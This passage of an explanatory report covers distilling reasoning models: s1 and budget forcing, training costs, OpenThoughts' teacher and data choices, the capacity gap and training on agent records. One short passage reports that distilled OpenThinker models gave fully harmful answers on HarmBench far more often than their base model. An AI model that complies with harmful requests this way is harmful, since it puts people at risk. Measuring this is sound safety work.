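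They tested the selection by training the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on other subsets. The model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 when trained on the chosen 1,000 questions, 36.7% with a random 1,000, and 26.7% with 1,000 chosen for diversity alone. Training on the 1,000 longest traces gave the best GPQA Diamond score, 59.6%, but worse results in mathematics than the chosen set. With all 59,000 examples, the model reached 53.3% on AIME, one more problem than with the chosen 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the experiment doesn't show whether the larger set is better. It is good evidence that 1,000 carefully chosen examples work better than 1,000 carelessly chosen ones, at least for this base model.

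The training run made five passes over 4.7 million tokens, about 1/900 of the text DeepSeek used to train R1's students. When the team cut examples off at 4,096 tokens, 74% of them lost their endings, so the model was seldom trained on reasoning that finished and led to an answer. That model averaged 20,721 tokens per AIME problem and solved 30%, while the one trained on complete examples averaged 6,984 and solved 50%.

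### Budget forcing

Budget forcing controls how long a trained model reasons. A reasoning model writes a special marker between its reasoning and its answer. To shorten the reasoning, the program running the model inserts this marker early. To lengthen it, the program blocks the marker and adds "Wait" to the trace, and the model continues from there.

In the s1 team's example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets two and is about to stop. The program then adds "Wait", and the model rereads the question, recounts and gets three. Willison points out that the programmer Theia Vogel had described the same trick a few weeks earlier.

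Blocking the marker four times gave a small benefit, raising s1's AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems solved. In a separate comparison with the marker blocked twice, "Wait" gave 53.3%, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no word at all each left the score at 50.0%. The evidence that "Wait" is the best word is therefore a difference of one problem. The gains levelled off at about six repetitions, and blocking the marker too often sent the model into loops.

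More reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy, either. Muennighoff and colleagues also sampled repeatedly from the model until an attempt fit within a length limit, and accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suspect that short attempts tend to have started on the right track, while long ones often contain mistakes the model is trying to fix. Budget forcing avoids this selection effect because it extends an attempt already under way.

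### The scores, and the switch to R1's traces

A week after releasing s1, the team had R1 write new traces for the same 1,000 questions and trained s1.1 on them by the same procedure, which allows a fairly clean comparison of the two teachers. The figures in the table come from *s1*, and a dash marks a score the paper does not give.

| Model | Teacher | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
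|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7 | – | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, no budget forcing | Gemini | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, "Wait" four times | Gemini | 56.7 | 36.7 | 92.2 | 58.6 |
| s1.1, no budget forcing | R1 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| s1.1, "Wait" twice | R1 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| o1-preview (closed) | – | 44.6 | – | 85.5 | 73.3 |

According to the paper's abstract, s1 beats o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. That figure is relative, and the absolute gap on AIME 2024 is 12 percentage points, or between three and four problems. Like Sky-T1, s1 scored well below o1-preview on GPQA Diamond.

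R1's traces helped most on AIME 2025, where the score without budget forcing rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. That exam is the better test because it took place after s1's release, so its problems could not have been in s1's training data. The other gains were between two and seven points. R1 also solved more of the 1,000 training problems correctly (63.0%), so the improvement may come partly from accuracy and partly from the way R1 reasons. The team also tried Claude 3.7 as a teacher and got worse results than with R1.

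DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, trained on 800,000 samples, scored 49.6% on AIME 2025 and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as s1.1. On AIME 2024, the comparison depends on who ran the test. DeepSeek reported 72.6% for its student, far above s1.1, but Muennighoff and colleagues also list 58.3%, which would make the two models almost equal.

### What the headline prices leave out

NovaSky's run used eight chips for 19 hours, or 152 chip-hours. It cost $450 at the cloud company Lambda's rates, or $2.96 per chip-hour. The s1 run used 16 chips for 26 minutes, or 6.9 chip-hours, and would have cost about $21 at the same rate.

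Published prices for s1 range from $6 to $50. Kellogg's blog post *S1* (2025) gives $6 without stating an hourly rate, and also misidentifies the teacher model as Qwen2.5. BGR, a technology news site, cites a Stanford engineer's estimate of about $20. SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI's o1-preview* (2025) gives an upper limit of $50 in its headline. All three figures describe the same 26 minutes of training, and different assumptions about the price of a chip-hour are enough to explain the range.

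| Price per chip-hour | Sky-T1 (152 chip-hours) | s1 (6.9 chip-hours) | s1 method on all 59,000 examples (394 chip-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.87 | $132 | $6 | $343 |
| $2.00 (DeepSeek's assumption for R1) | $304 | $14 | $788 |
| $2.96 (implied by NovaSky) | $450 | $21 | $1,166 |
| $7.21 | $1,096 | $50 | $2,841 |

None of these figures includes the cost of pretraining the base model or what Alibaba and Google spent developing the two teachers. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on trillions of tokens. On the same assumptions as the estimate for DeepSeek's students, pretraining a model of this size would take about 133,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or roughly $400,000 at NovaSky's rate.

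Making the data probably cost more than training s1 did. Gemini wrote traces averaging 3,600 tokens for all 59,029 questions, or about 212 million tokens, and the team used fewer than 2% of the traces. At the $2.19 per million tokens that DeepSeek charged for R1's output, they would cost about $465, or 22 times the price of the training run. Running two Qwen models on tens of thousands of questions and having Claude mark their answers added to the cost. NovaSky similarly leaves out the cost of generating solutions with QwQ, including the ones it threw away, and of having GPT-4o-mini rewrite them.

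The headline prices for Sky-T1 and s1 exclude salaries and the cost of other training runs. The s1 team's comparison run on all 59,000 examples used 57 times as much computing as training the released model. NovaSky trained smaller models and tried other data mixtures before settling on a recipe.

As with R1, though, later developers avoid most of these costs. Even the traces are free in this case, because both teams published their data and code. Others can repeat the final fine-tuning step for about $20 for s1 or $450 for Sky-T1, and can use a newer base model or traces from a better teacher.

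Kellogg also concludes that OpenAI would have little hope of noticing someone collecting training data with 1,000 requests, since one person might send that many in normal use. The s1 team's experience only partly supports this, because the team sent Google about 59,000 questions to get its 1,000 examples.

### Do traces bring out ability or add it?

Surprisingly, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, almost half of them wrong, nearly doubled a model's AIME score. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the base model was already exposed to a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the s1 result and describes reasoning as latent in the pretrained weights. On this view, a trace mainly teaches habits, such as working in small steps, checking results and going back after a mistake. The rival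 view is that a good teacher's traces also give the student new abilities.

If traces only teach habits, it should not matter much whether their answers are right. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested this directly. They had a small Qwen model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. They then trained one copy of each base model on the correct solutions and another on the wrong ones. To compare the two, they calculated

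share of gain kept = (accuracy after wrong solutions − base accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after correct solutions − base accuracy)

The result was 94.7% on mathematics benchmarks. Training on wrong solutions improved a 4-billion-parameter model by 21.5 points on the problems those solutions got wrong, compared with 23.3 points for a copy trained on correct solutions to the same problems.

The variety of problems also mattered little. For the same total number of attempts, 500 problems with 128 attempts each worked about as well as 16,000 problems with four each. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained models only on problems that the base model already solved in at least seven of eight tries. These models still improved on other benchmarks, even though they could have learned few new facts from such problems.

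This is the best evidence so far for the habits view, and it suggests that the filtering in DeepSeek's and NovaSky's recipes matters less than it seems. But the main teacher in these experiments had only 4 billion parameters and was smaller than several of its students, so it had little knowledge to pass on. A wrong solution can also be mostly correct steps with one slip near the end. The experiments show that a student can gain a lot without learning new facts, but they leave open what a much stronger teacher might add.

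There is also a problem with the measure. Yu and colleagues, like the s1 team, report how often a model is right in a single attempt. A higher score could mean that the model now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally, or that it solves problems it never could before. To separate the two, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem in a fraction *p* of its attempts, then

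pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

When *p* is 1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but pass@256 is 92%. If the model cannot solve the problem at all, pass@256 is zero. A method that only brings out existing ability should therefore raise pass@1 a lot and pass@256 very little.

By this measure, distillation does seem to extend what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models built from it, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and a model trained by reinforcement learning. They found that the base model's range limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. The distilled model, however, clearly beat the base model at every value of *k*, and they conclude that it had picked up new patterns of reasoning from R1. Pass@k is an imperfect test on AIME because every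 answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 tries.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) accepts that distillation can widen a model's range. After comparing DeepSeek's student with one trained only on questions the base model could already answer, it attributes the wider range to new knowledge in R1's 800,000 samples rather than new patterns of reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave models a teacher's guidance on problems at or just beyond the limit of their ability, then used reinforcement learning to consolidate what they had learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models, which also suggests that a teacher can extend a student's range if its guidance targets such problems.

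An older result is a reason not to read too much into a student model's fluency. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models because they wrote in the same confident, well-organised way as ChatGPT. On standard benchmarks, the models were no better than their base models, and on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, those trained on a broad range of answers stayed level or got worse.

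Sky-T1 and s1 did improve on benchmarks, probably because they copied the style of reasoning traces. That style includes checking a sum and trying a second method, which, unlike a polished tone, help a model solve any problem it has the knowledge for.

The GPQA Diamond scores fit this explanation. s1.1, trained on 1,000 examples, scored 60.6%, and DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on 800,000, scored only 62.1%, while R1 itself scored 71.5%. Most of a 32-billion-parameter model's knowledge of chemistry or physics comes from pretraining, and neither set of traces changed that much. The evidence that distillation adds ability comes mainly from large datasets and strong teachers, while the evidence that it brings out existing ability comes from small datasets, so both views may be right about different cases. Someone with 1,000 examples and $20 should expect to get roughly the ability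 the base model already has, so the quality of the free base models matters at least as much as the quality of the traces.

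## OpenThoughts: which traces and which teachers work best

DeepSeek published its six distilled models but not the 800,000 samples used to train them, so other groups could use the models but could not repeat or improve the training. The OpenThoughts project, which includes researchers from Stanford, the University of Washington, the company Bespoke Labs and about a dozen other institutions, set out to match those models with fully public data. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025; final version at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026) reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a training set of reasoning traces, and finds that the best model is not always the best teacher.

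### From 17,000 examples to 1.2 million

The first dataset in the line, Bespoke-Stratos-17K, reused Sky-T1's question sources, but R1 wrote the traces. R1 attempted 173,000 questions for the next dataset, OpenThoughts-114K, and the team removed the traces that failed a check, according to Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B*. OpenThoughts2-1M added more sources of questions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on it was the first model built from public reasoning data to match DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

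The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model from each generation. The LiveCodeBench column covers problems from May 2023 to May 2024.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
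| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

The last step added only a fifth more examples but raised the AIME 2025 score by almost 15 points, so most of that gain came from a better recipe. The team found that recipe by varying one stage of the process at a time. For each experiment, they produced 31,600 examples and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. The main score was the average over eight benchmarks (three in mathematics, three in programming and two in science), and the team carried the winning option forward to the next stage. The standard error was usually about half a point, so gaps of less than a point mean little. The team did not use four other tests, including AIME 2025, to make these decisions.

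Having R1 answer the questions for one dataset cost about $300 in API fees. The team also searched a large collection of web text for free traces, but even the closest matches did not resemble a reasoning model's long traces, so public data of this kind has to come from a teacher model.

### Choosing the questions

The team tested 62 sources of questions: 27 for programming, 21 for mathematics and 14 for science. With the same teacher and the same number of examples, the best programming source gave an average score of 38.8 and the worst 21.6. The best was a forum for code golf, in which people solve programming puzzles in as few characters as possible.

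Questions written by models worked about as well as questions written by people. On the mathematics benchmarks, the best model-written source scored 58.8 and NuminaMath, the human-written collection that supplied most of s1's initial pool, scored 58.5. The best science questions came from a physics forum and from organic chemistry textbooks.

Mixing questions from many sources made the results worse. Programming questions from the two best sources gave a score of 41.3, compared with 36.4 for the best 16. In mathematics, a single source did best. A wider mixture adds variety but also brings in weaker questions.

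Choosing the harder questions within a source helped. For mathematics, the team had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer each question and kept the questions with the longest answers. This gave an average of 41.9, against 35.2 for random selection. The same method raised the science result from 33.8 to 35.9. For programming, the best method was to have GPT-4o-mini, another small model, rate each question's difficulty, which raised the average from 39.7 to 43.0. But that gain came entirely from mathematics and science. On the programming benchmarks, random selection did slightly better (28.6 against 27.7).

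### Duplicates, repeated answers and wrong answers

Removing duplicate questions had little effect. For science questions, OpenThoughts tested three levels of strictness, each with one, four or 16 answers per question, and all nine results fell between 34.2 and 36.2.

Asking the teacher the same question repeatedly worked almost as well as finding new questions. A dataset of 31,600 examples with 16 answers per question contains only about 2,000 different questions, yet in programming and science it matched datasets with far more different questions. Mathematics was a partial exception, with a score of 41.7 for one answer per question and 40.1 for 16. (The paper's text describes four answers as the best option for mathematics, but its results show a score of only 39.2.) The team still chose 16 answers for every subject because this produces 16 times as much data from a limited supply of good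 questions. Yu and colleagues later also found that using few questions with many attempts at each did little harm.

The team then generated twice as many answers as it needed and tested filters meant to discard the worse half. In mathematics, no filter beat discarding half at random, which scored 41.6. Having a GPT model check the answers scored 40.0. Some filters beat random selection in programming and science, but none clearly beat keeping all the answers, so the final recipe has no answer filter. DeepSeek's rule against traces with long paragraphs cut the programming score from 39.8 to 30.3.

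Filtering may still be worthwhile for larger students. On the older OpenThoughts-114K data, checking answers lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised the 32-billion-parameter model's from 62.1 to 64.5. Imitating mistakes may hurt a larger model more, although the unchecked dataset was also about 50% larger.

Shortening the traces hurt the student far more than leaving in wrong answers. In a test with 12,000 examples, the team removed self-reflection, which words such as "wait" tend to introduce. This cut the average trace from 11,593 tokens to 328, and the student's average score over four benchmarks fell from 51.4 to 26.3. Because the edit removed 97% of the text, we can't tell whether the drop came from losing the self-reflection itself or just from the shorter working.

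### Choosing the teacher

R1 had generated the traces in all the earlier main experiments. The team then compared it as a teacher with two smaller open-weight models: Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released in March 2025 as the successor to the preview model used as Sky-T1's teacher. QwQ-32B's students had the highest overall average whichever subject the traces covered. With mathematics traces, QwQ-32B's students averaged 44.2, R1's 41.6 and Phi's 30.6. With programming traces, the averages were 44.2, 42.3 and 29.0, in the same order.

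The next table compares each teacher's results with those of students trained on its traces in the same subject. The teacher columns average the benchmark scores that Guha and colleagues give for each model.

| Teacher | Maths, teacher | Maths, student | Code, teacher | Code, student | Science, teacher | Science, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.2 | 71.6 | 59.9 | 29.5 | 67.5 | 48.0 |
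| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.1 | 64.8 | 58.8 | 27.2 | 83.0 | 49.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 85.4 | 49.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 75.2 | 36.4 |

The paper calls QwQ-32B the weaker model, because R1 beat it by between 8 and 23 points on three tests, two of them in science. In mathematics and programming, however, QwQ-32B's own averages were about a point higher than R1's, so its success as a teacher there is not a case of a weaker model teaching better. Science gives clearer evidence. R1 led by more than 15 points as a test-taker, but its students led by only one. Phi is an even more striking case, since it came within four points of QwQ-32B in mathematics while its students finished 23 points behind. (Its programming scores say little about its ability, because it often left out the tags that the test software uses to find code.)

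Using a closed model as the teacher did not help either. The s1 team had already found Claude 3.7 to be a worse teacher than R1, and the student trained from Claude 3.7 scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, almost 17 points below s1.1.

*Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025), an earlier study, found the opposite ranking, with R1's traces training students more efficiently than QwQ's. It appeared in the same month as QwQ-32B, so it probably used the weaker preview version of QwQ, which would explain the disagreement.

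*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) supports the main finding with a larger comparison. The researchers had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five base models on each teacher's traces. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests for five of the teachers.

| Teacher | Own score | Qwen3-14B student | Qwen3-4B student | Qwen2.5-7B student | Qwen2.5-3B student | Llama-3.1-8B student |
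|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 29.6 | 28.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 33.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 34.2 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 33.3 | 28.2 |

A teacher with 4 billion parameters beat R1 by four to six points for three of the five students and was about as good for the other two. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were poor teachers despite their high scores. Four of the students belong to the Qwen family, which may favour Qwen teachers, although Yang and colleagues found no simple rule based on family or size.

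They propose a measure of how well a trace suits a student, the rank-surprisal ratio. A token's surprisal is −log *p*, the same quantity that distillation minimises. Its rank is its position when the student's candidate tokens are listed from most to least probable. For a whole trace,

ratio = sum of the ranks ÷ sum of the surprisals

and a low ratio is better. In the jacket example, the student gave the division sign a probability of 0.10. If only the multiplication sign was more probable, the division sign has rank 2 and a ratio of 2 ÷ 2.30, or 0.87. A token the student already expects, with a probability of 0.9 and rank 1, has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.105, or 9.5, and teaches it almost nothing. A token with a probability of 0.001 and rank 400 has a ratio of 58, because it is too far from anything the student would write. Good traces are full of tokens like the division sign, which the student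 would seldom choose but which are near the top of its list. Across the five students, the ratio's correlation with results after training averaged 0.86, where 1 would mean that it ranked the teachers perfectly.

Closeness between teacher and student seems to matter in on-policy distillation too, where the teacher grades the student's own text. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter student that learned from a version of itself improved by reinforcement learning but gained little from a stronger 7-billion-parameter model. In another experiment the paper cites, though, the teacher whose predictions were initially closest to the student's did not produce the best result.

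A group building a distillation cascade therefore doesn't need the strongest available model as its teacher. A mid-sized open-weight model from the right family may work just as well, and many more people have the hardware to run one.

### The finished dataset and model

According to Open Thoughts' *OpenThoughts3 1.2M*, the team built OpenThoughts3-1.2M by selecting 75,000 questions and having QwQ-32B answer each one 16 times. The dataset has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. Generating the traces took 22,000 GPU-hours, or about eight weeks on 16 chips. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took another 25,000 GPU-hours on older chips. At the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed for R1, both steps together would cost $94,000, excluding the experiments. That is about 200 times the price of Sky-T1's final run, though here too others can download the data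 for free.

OpenThinker3-7B scored 53% on AIME 2025, 51% on LiveCodeBench problems from June 2024 to January 2025, and 54% on GPQA Diamond. Guha and colleagues report that these scores are 15.3, 17.2 and 20.5 points higher than those of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. OpenThinker3-7B averaged 55.3 over 12 tests, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's model.

The reported GPQA gain is almost certainly overstated. It relies on a score of 33.2% for DeepSeek's model, but DeepSeek reported 49.1%, and another experiment in the OpenThoughts paper, averaged over 43 runs, gives 48.8%. Against those figures, the gain is about five points. The gains in mathematics and programming look more solid, and they came on tests the team had not used to make its decisions. The recipe also works outside the Qwen family. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 of the examples raised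 its AIME 2025 score from almost zero to 30.3%.

Hugging Face, the company behind the model-sharing site, ran a similar project called Open R1. It aimed to reproduce DeepSeek's distilled models from public data first, then R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and then the whole training process from a base model. It completed the first step in May 2025 by releasing Mixture-of-Thoughts, a collection of 350,000 verified R1 traces. According to Open R1's *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, a model trained on these traces for five passes scored 52.7% on AIME 2024 and 52.8% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's model scored 51.3% and 52.4% on the same tests, which is further evidence that 33.2% was too low.

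Open R1 matched DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student with fewer than half as many examples. People could keep training new models on R1's traces even if every copy of R1 disappeared. The projects also build on each other's data. About 600,000 of the examples in OpenThoughts2-1M came from Open R1's mathematics collection. A later branch, OpenThoughts-Agent, extends the approach to agent records.

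### When the teacher is too strong

Very small models can learn badly from long traces. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 competition problems. One comparison used long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and short ones from an ordinary chat model. The other used solutions from two ordinary Qwen models, with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests.

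| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, while larger ones did better with long traces. Only the three students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, two from Qwen and one from Llama, did better with the smaller teacher. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of one long trace to four short ones raised its score to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites later work in which even a small amount of long-trace data made small students much worse.

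But the size limit isn't fixed. DeepSeek's smallest student, with only 1.5 billion parameters, learned from long traces well enough to score 28.9% on AIME 2024. It had more than 100 times as many examples and started from a model specialised in mathematics. Li and colleagues found that a specialised small model had less trouble with long traces than a general one, and suspect that small models struggle partly because they lack knowledge of the subject.

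Researchers call this problem the capacity gap. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge and colleagues, 2025) describes a U-shaped curve in which a student's error first falls as its teacher gets better, then rises. A student of a given size therefore learns best from a teacher of a particular size. The study also reproduces the curve in two much simpler settings, one of them a small neural network.

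Two reports found the same effect with distillation during pretraining. *Ministral 3* (2026) says that Mistral got better small models by distilling from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), weaker teachers improved stronger students, and giving a teacher more parameters or more training sometimes made its student worse. Pretraining differs from fine-tuning on traces, so these results support the general pattern more than any particular choice of teacher.

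The capacity gap can also be overstated. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends checking that the student has improved on its starting point, and choosing the better teacher when the candidates differ substantially. This fits the results above, where R1 and QwQ-32B were close enough in ability that their suitability for the student could decide the outcome.

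### Gain and loss along a chain

OpenThinker3-7B scored 55.3 on average, about 86% of its teacher's 64.2. If each model in a chain kept 86% of its teacher's score, the third student would score 64% of what the original teacher did. But much of the loss here probably came from the student being less than a quarter of its teacher's size, and the models in a chain don't have to get smaller at every step.

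Evidence on teachers that were themselves distilled is mixed. Li and colleagues used what appears to be DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student as a teacher. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 33.5 when trained on that teacher's traces and 40.3 when trained on those of QwQ-32B-Preview. A Llama model of the same size did slightly better with the distilled teacher, 33.3 against 32.5. Qwen3-8B, which taught so well in the comparison of 11 teachers, was itself partly distilled from larger Alibaba models. A distilled model can be a good teacher, but these studies don't follow the same abilities through three or four generations, so they can't show how quickly losses build up.

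Students sometimes outperform their teachers. OpenThinker3-7B beat its teacher, QwQ-32B, by 72.4% to 69.9% on JEEBench, a set of questions from India's engineering entrance exam. Guha and colleagues found a larger gain on a legal task, classifying US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither. R1 was right 73.9% of the time. The team had R1 classify 2,000 opinions five times each, kept the traces that agreed with the majority and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. That model was right 81.9% of the time without having seen any human labels. Selecting the traces had removed many of the teacher's errors, as it had in R1's own development. Majority voting works unusually well on a task with only three possible answers.

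Students rarely outscore their teachers in mathematics. None of the 55 students in the study by Yang and colleagues did, though each was trained on only 5,000 problems. Guha and colleagues leave open whether students would overtake their teachers with more data.

Reinforcement learning can add ability between distillations. Two groups applied it to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, which had averaged 42.9 on the OpenThoughts tests. The resulting models, AceReason-7B and Skywork-7B, averaged 52.9 and 51.6, in line with DeepSeek's prediction. A chain that alternates distillation and reinforcement learning can recover some of the ability lost in distillation, if a program can check the answers.

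Some weaknesses hardly show in benchmark averages. The OpenThoughts team tested models on versions of simple word problems that differ in their details but are solved the same way. OpenThinker-32B solved nearly every instance of two versions and almost none of a third. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were much more consistent. QwQ-32B also fluctuated, even though Alibaba had trained it with reinforcement learning, so distillation can't be the only cause.

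The training also unintentionally weakened the models' safeguards. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, including some about cybercrime, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave fully harmful answers 14.5% of the time. The figure was 36.8% for OpenThinker-7B, 42.8% for OpenThinker2-7B and 55.5% for OpenThinker3-7B. The team considers the lack of safety examples in OpenThinker3-7B's training data a likely reason for the decline in safety.

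## Training on agent records: software tasks and hacking exercises

The students described so far learned mainly to answer exam questions. A hacker looking for a flaw in a real program reads a lot of code, runs the program, looks at the result and tries something else, often dozens of times. Mathematics traces give a student no practice at this, so developers train on agent records, which are logs of a model working with tools, including its reasoning, its commands and their results.

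### How an agent record differs from a reasoning trace

An agent record holds the commands a teacher model issues during a task and the computer's replies. For example, the teacher might have to fix a calendar program that shows the wrong date on 29 February. It lists the program's files, runs the tests, reads the error message, opens the file that handles leap years, changes a line and runs the tests again. Supervised fine-tuning on this record works as it does on a reasoning trace, except that developers normally train the student to predict only the tokens the teacher wrote, because the student will never have to write the computer's replies.

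For a mathematics problem, the teacher needs only the text of the question, but an agent needs an isolated computer with the program, its tests and everything else the program depends on. Agent records are also longer. In one dataset from *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), they averaged about 14,700 tokens, nearly three times the average for DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. At the end, a program checks whether the agent finished the job, for instance by running the tests, but this doesn't show which of the agent's commands helped.

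Long tasks are hard to learn because small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing *n* steps is pⁿ. Over 40 steps, that chance is 67% when *p* is 0.99 and 45% when *p* is 0.98. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so it helps if the records include some repairs.

### What OpenThoughts-Agent found

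Raoof and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments on how to build a set of agent records, changing one stage at a time as the original OpenThoughts project did. The teacher in most experiments was a compressed version of GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It produced 10,000 records for each experiment, and the team fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on them. They tested the resulting models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a quicker 100-task substitute called TBLite, and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes a reported problem in a Python project.

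The choice of tasks mattered most. The team compared 95 sources of tasks, and the students' SWE-bench scores ranged from 0% to 32.3%. The highest score came from training on SWE-smith, a collection of bugs that researchers had planted in real projects, but that student scored only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench. A student trained on questions from Super User, a forum about everyday computer problems, scored lower on SWE-bench (13.3%) but higher on Terminal-Bench (10.9%). A mixture of the four best sources gave more balanced results than any one source. Harder tasks were better, as with reasoning traces. Choosing the tasks that drew the longest answers from GPT-5 raised the average score from 14.1% to 17.4%.

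The team then gave the same tasks to five teachers. The table shows the scores of the students.

| Teacher | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (compressed) | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 | 18.6 |
| GLM-5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 | 18.3 |
| GLM-4.6 (compressed) | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (closed) | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 11.9 |

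GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model, scored highest of the five on these benchmarks but was the worst teacher. OpenAI withholds its models' raw reasoning, which may have left the student less to learn from. The first three teachers are too close to rank, but Raoof and colleagues chose GLM-4.7 because it came first on a measure that gives the three tests equal weight.

Longer records also made better training data. Dropping records with fewer than five turns raised scores, even when both student models trained on the same number of tokens (18.0%, against 14.5% for the student trained on a random selection). Very short records probably contain few repairs.

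Repeating tasks worked less well than it had in mathematics, where answering each question 16 times was almost as good as adding new questions. Increasing the data from 31,600 to 100,000 records with extra attempts at the same tasks did not clearly improve scores. Part of the cause was the smallest source, which had 997 questions about the cryptocurrency platform Tezos. Scores began to rise again after the team used a model to rewrite those questions into more than 21,000 variants.

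The final dataset has 100,000 records. Training Qwen3-32B on it produced OpenThinker-Agent-32B. The table compares that model with Nemotron-Terminal-32B, which Nvidia had trained from the same base model on 264,000 examples.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B (base) | Nemotron-Terminal-32B | OpenThinker-Agent-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 29.1 | 41.9 | 54.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5 | 25.1 | 26.2 |
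| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 28.9 | 24.9 | 32.4 |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 85.9 |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 6.8 | 62.6 | 47.8 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 9.7 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| FinanceAgent | 9.3 | 40.7 | 44.0 |
| Average | 22.8 | 40.9 | 44.8 |

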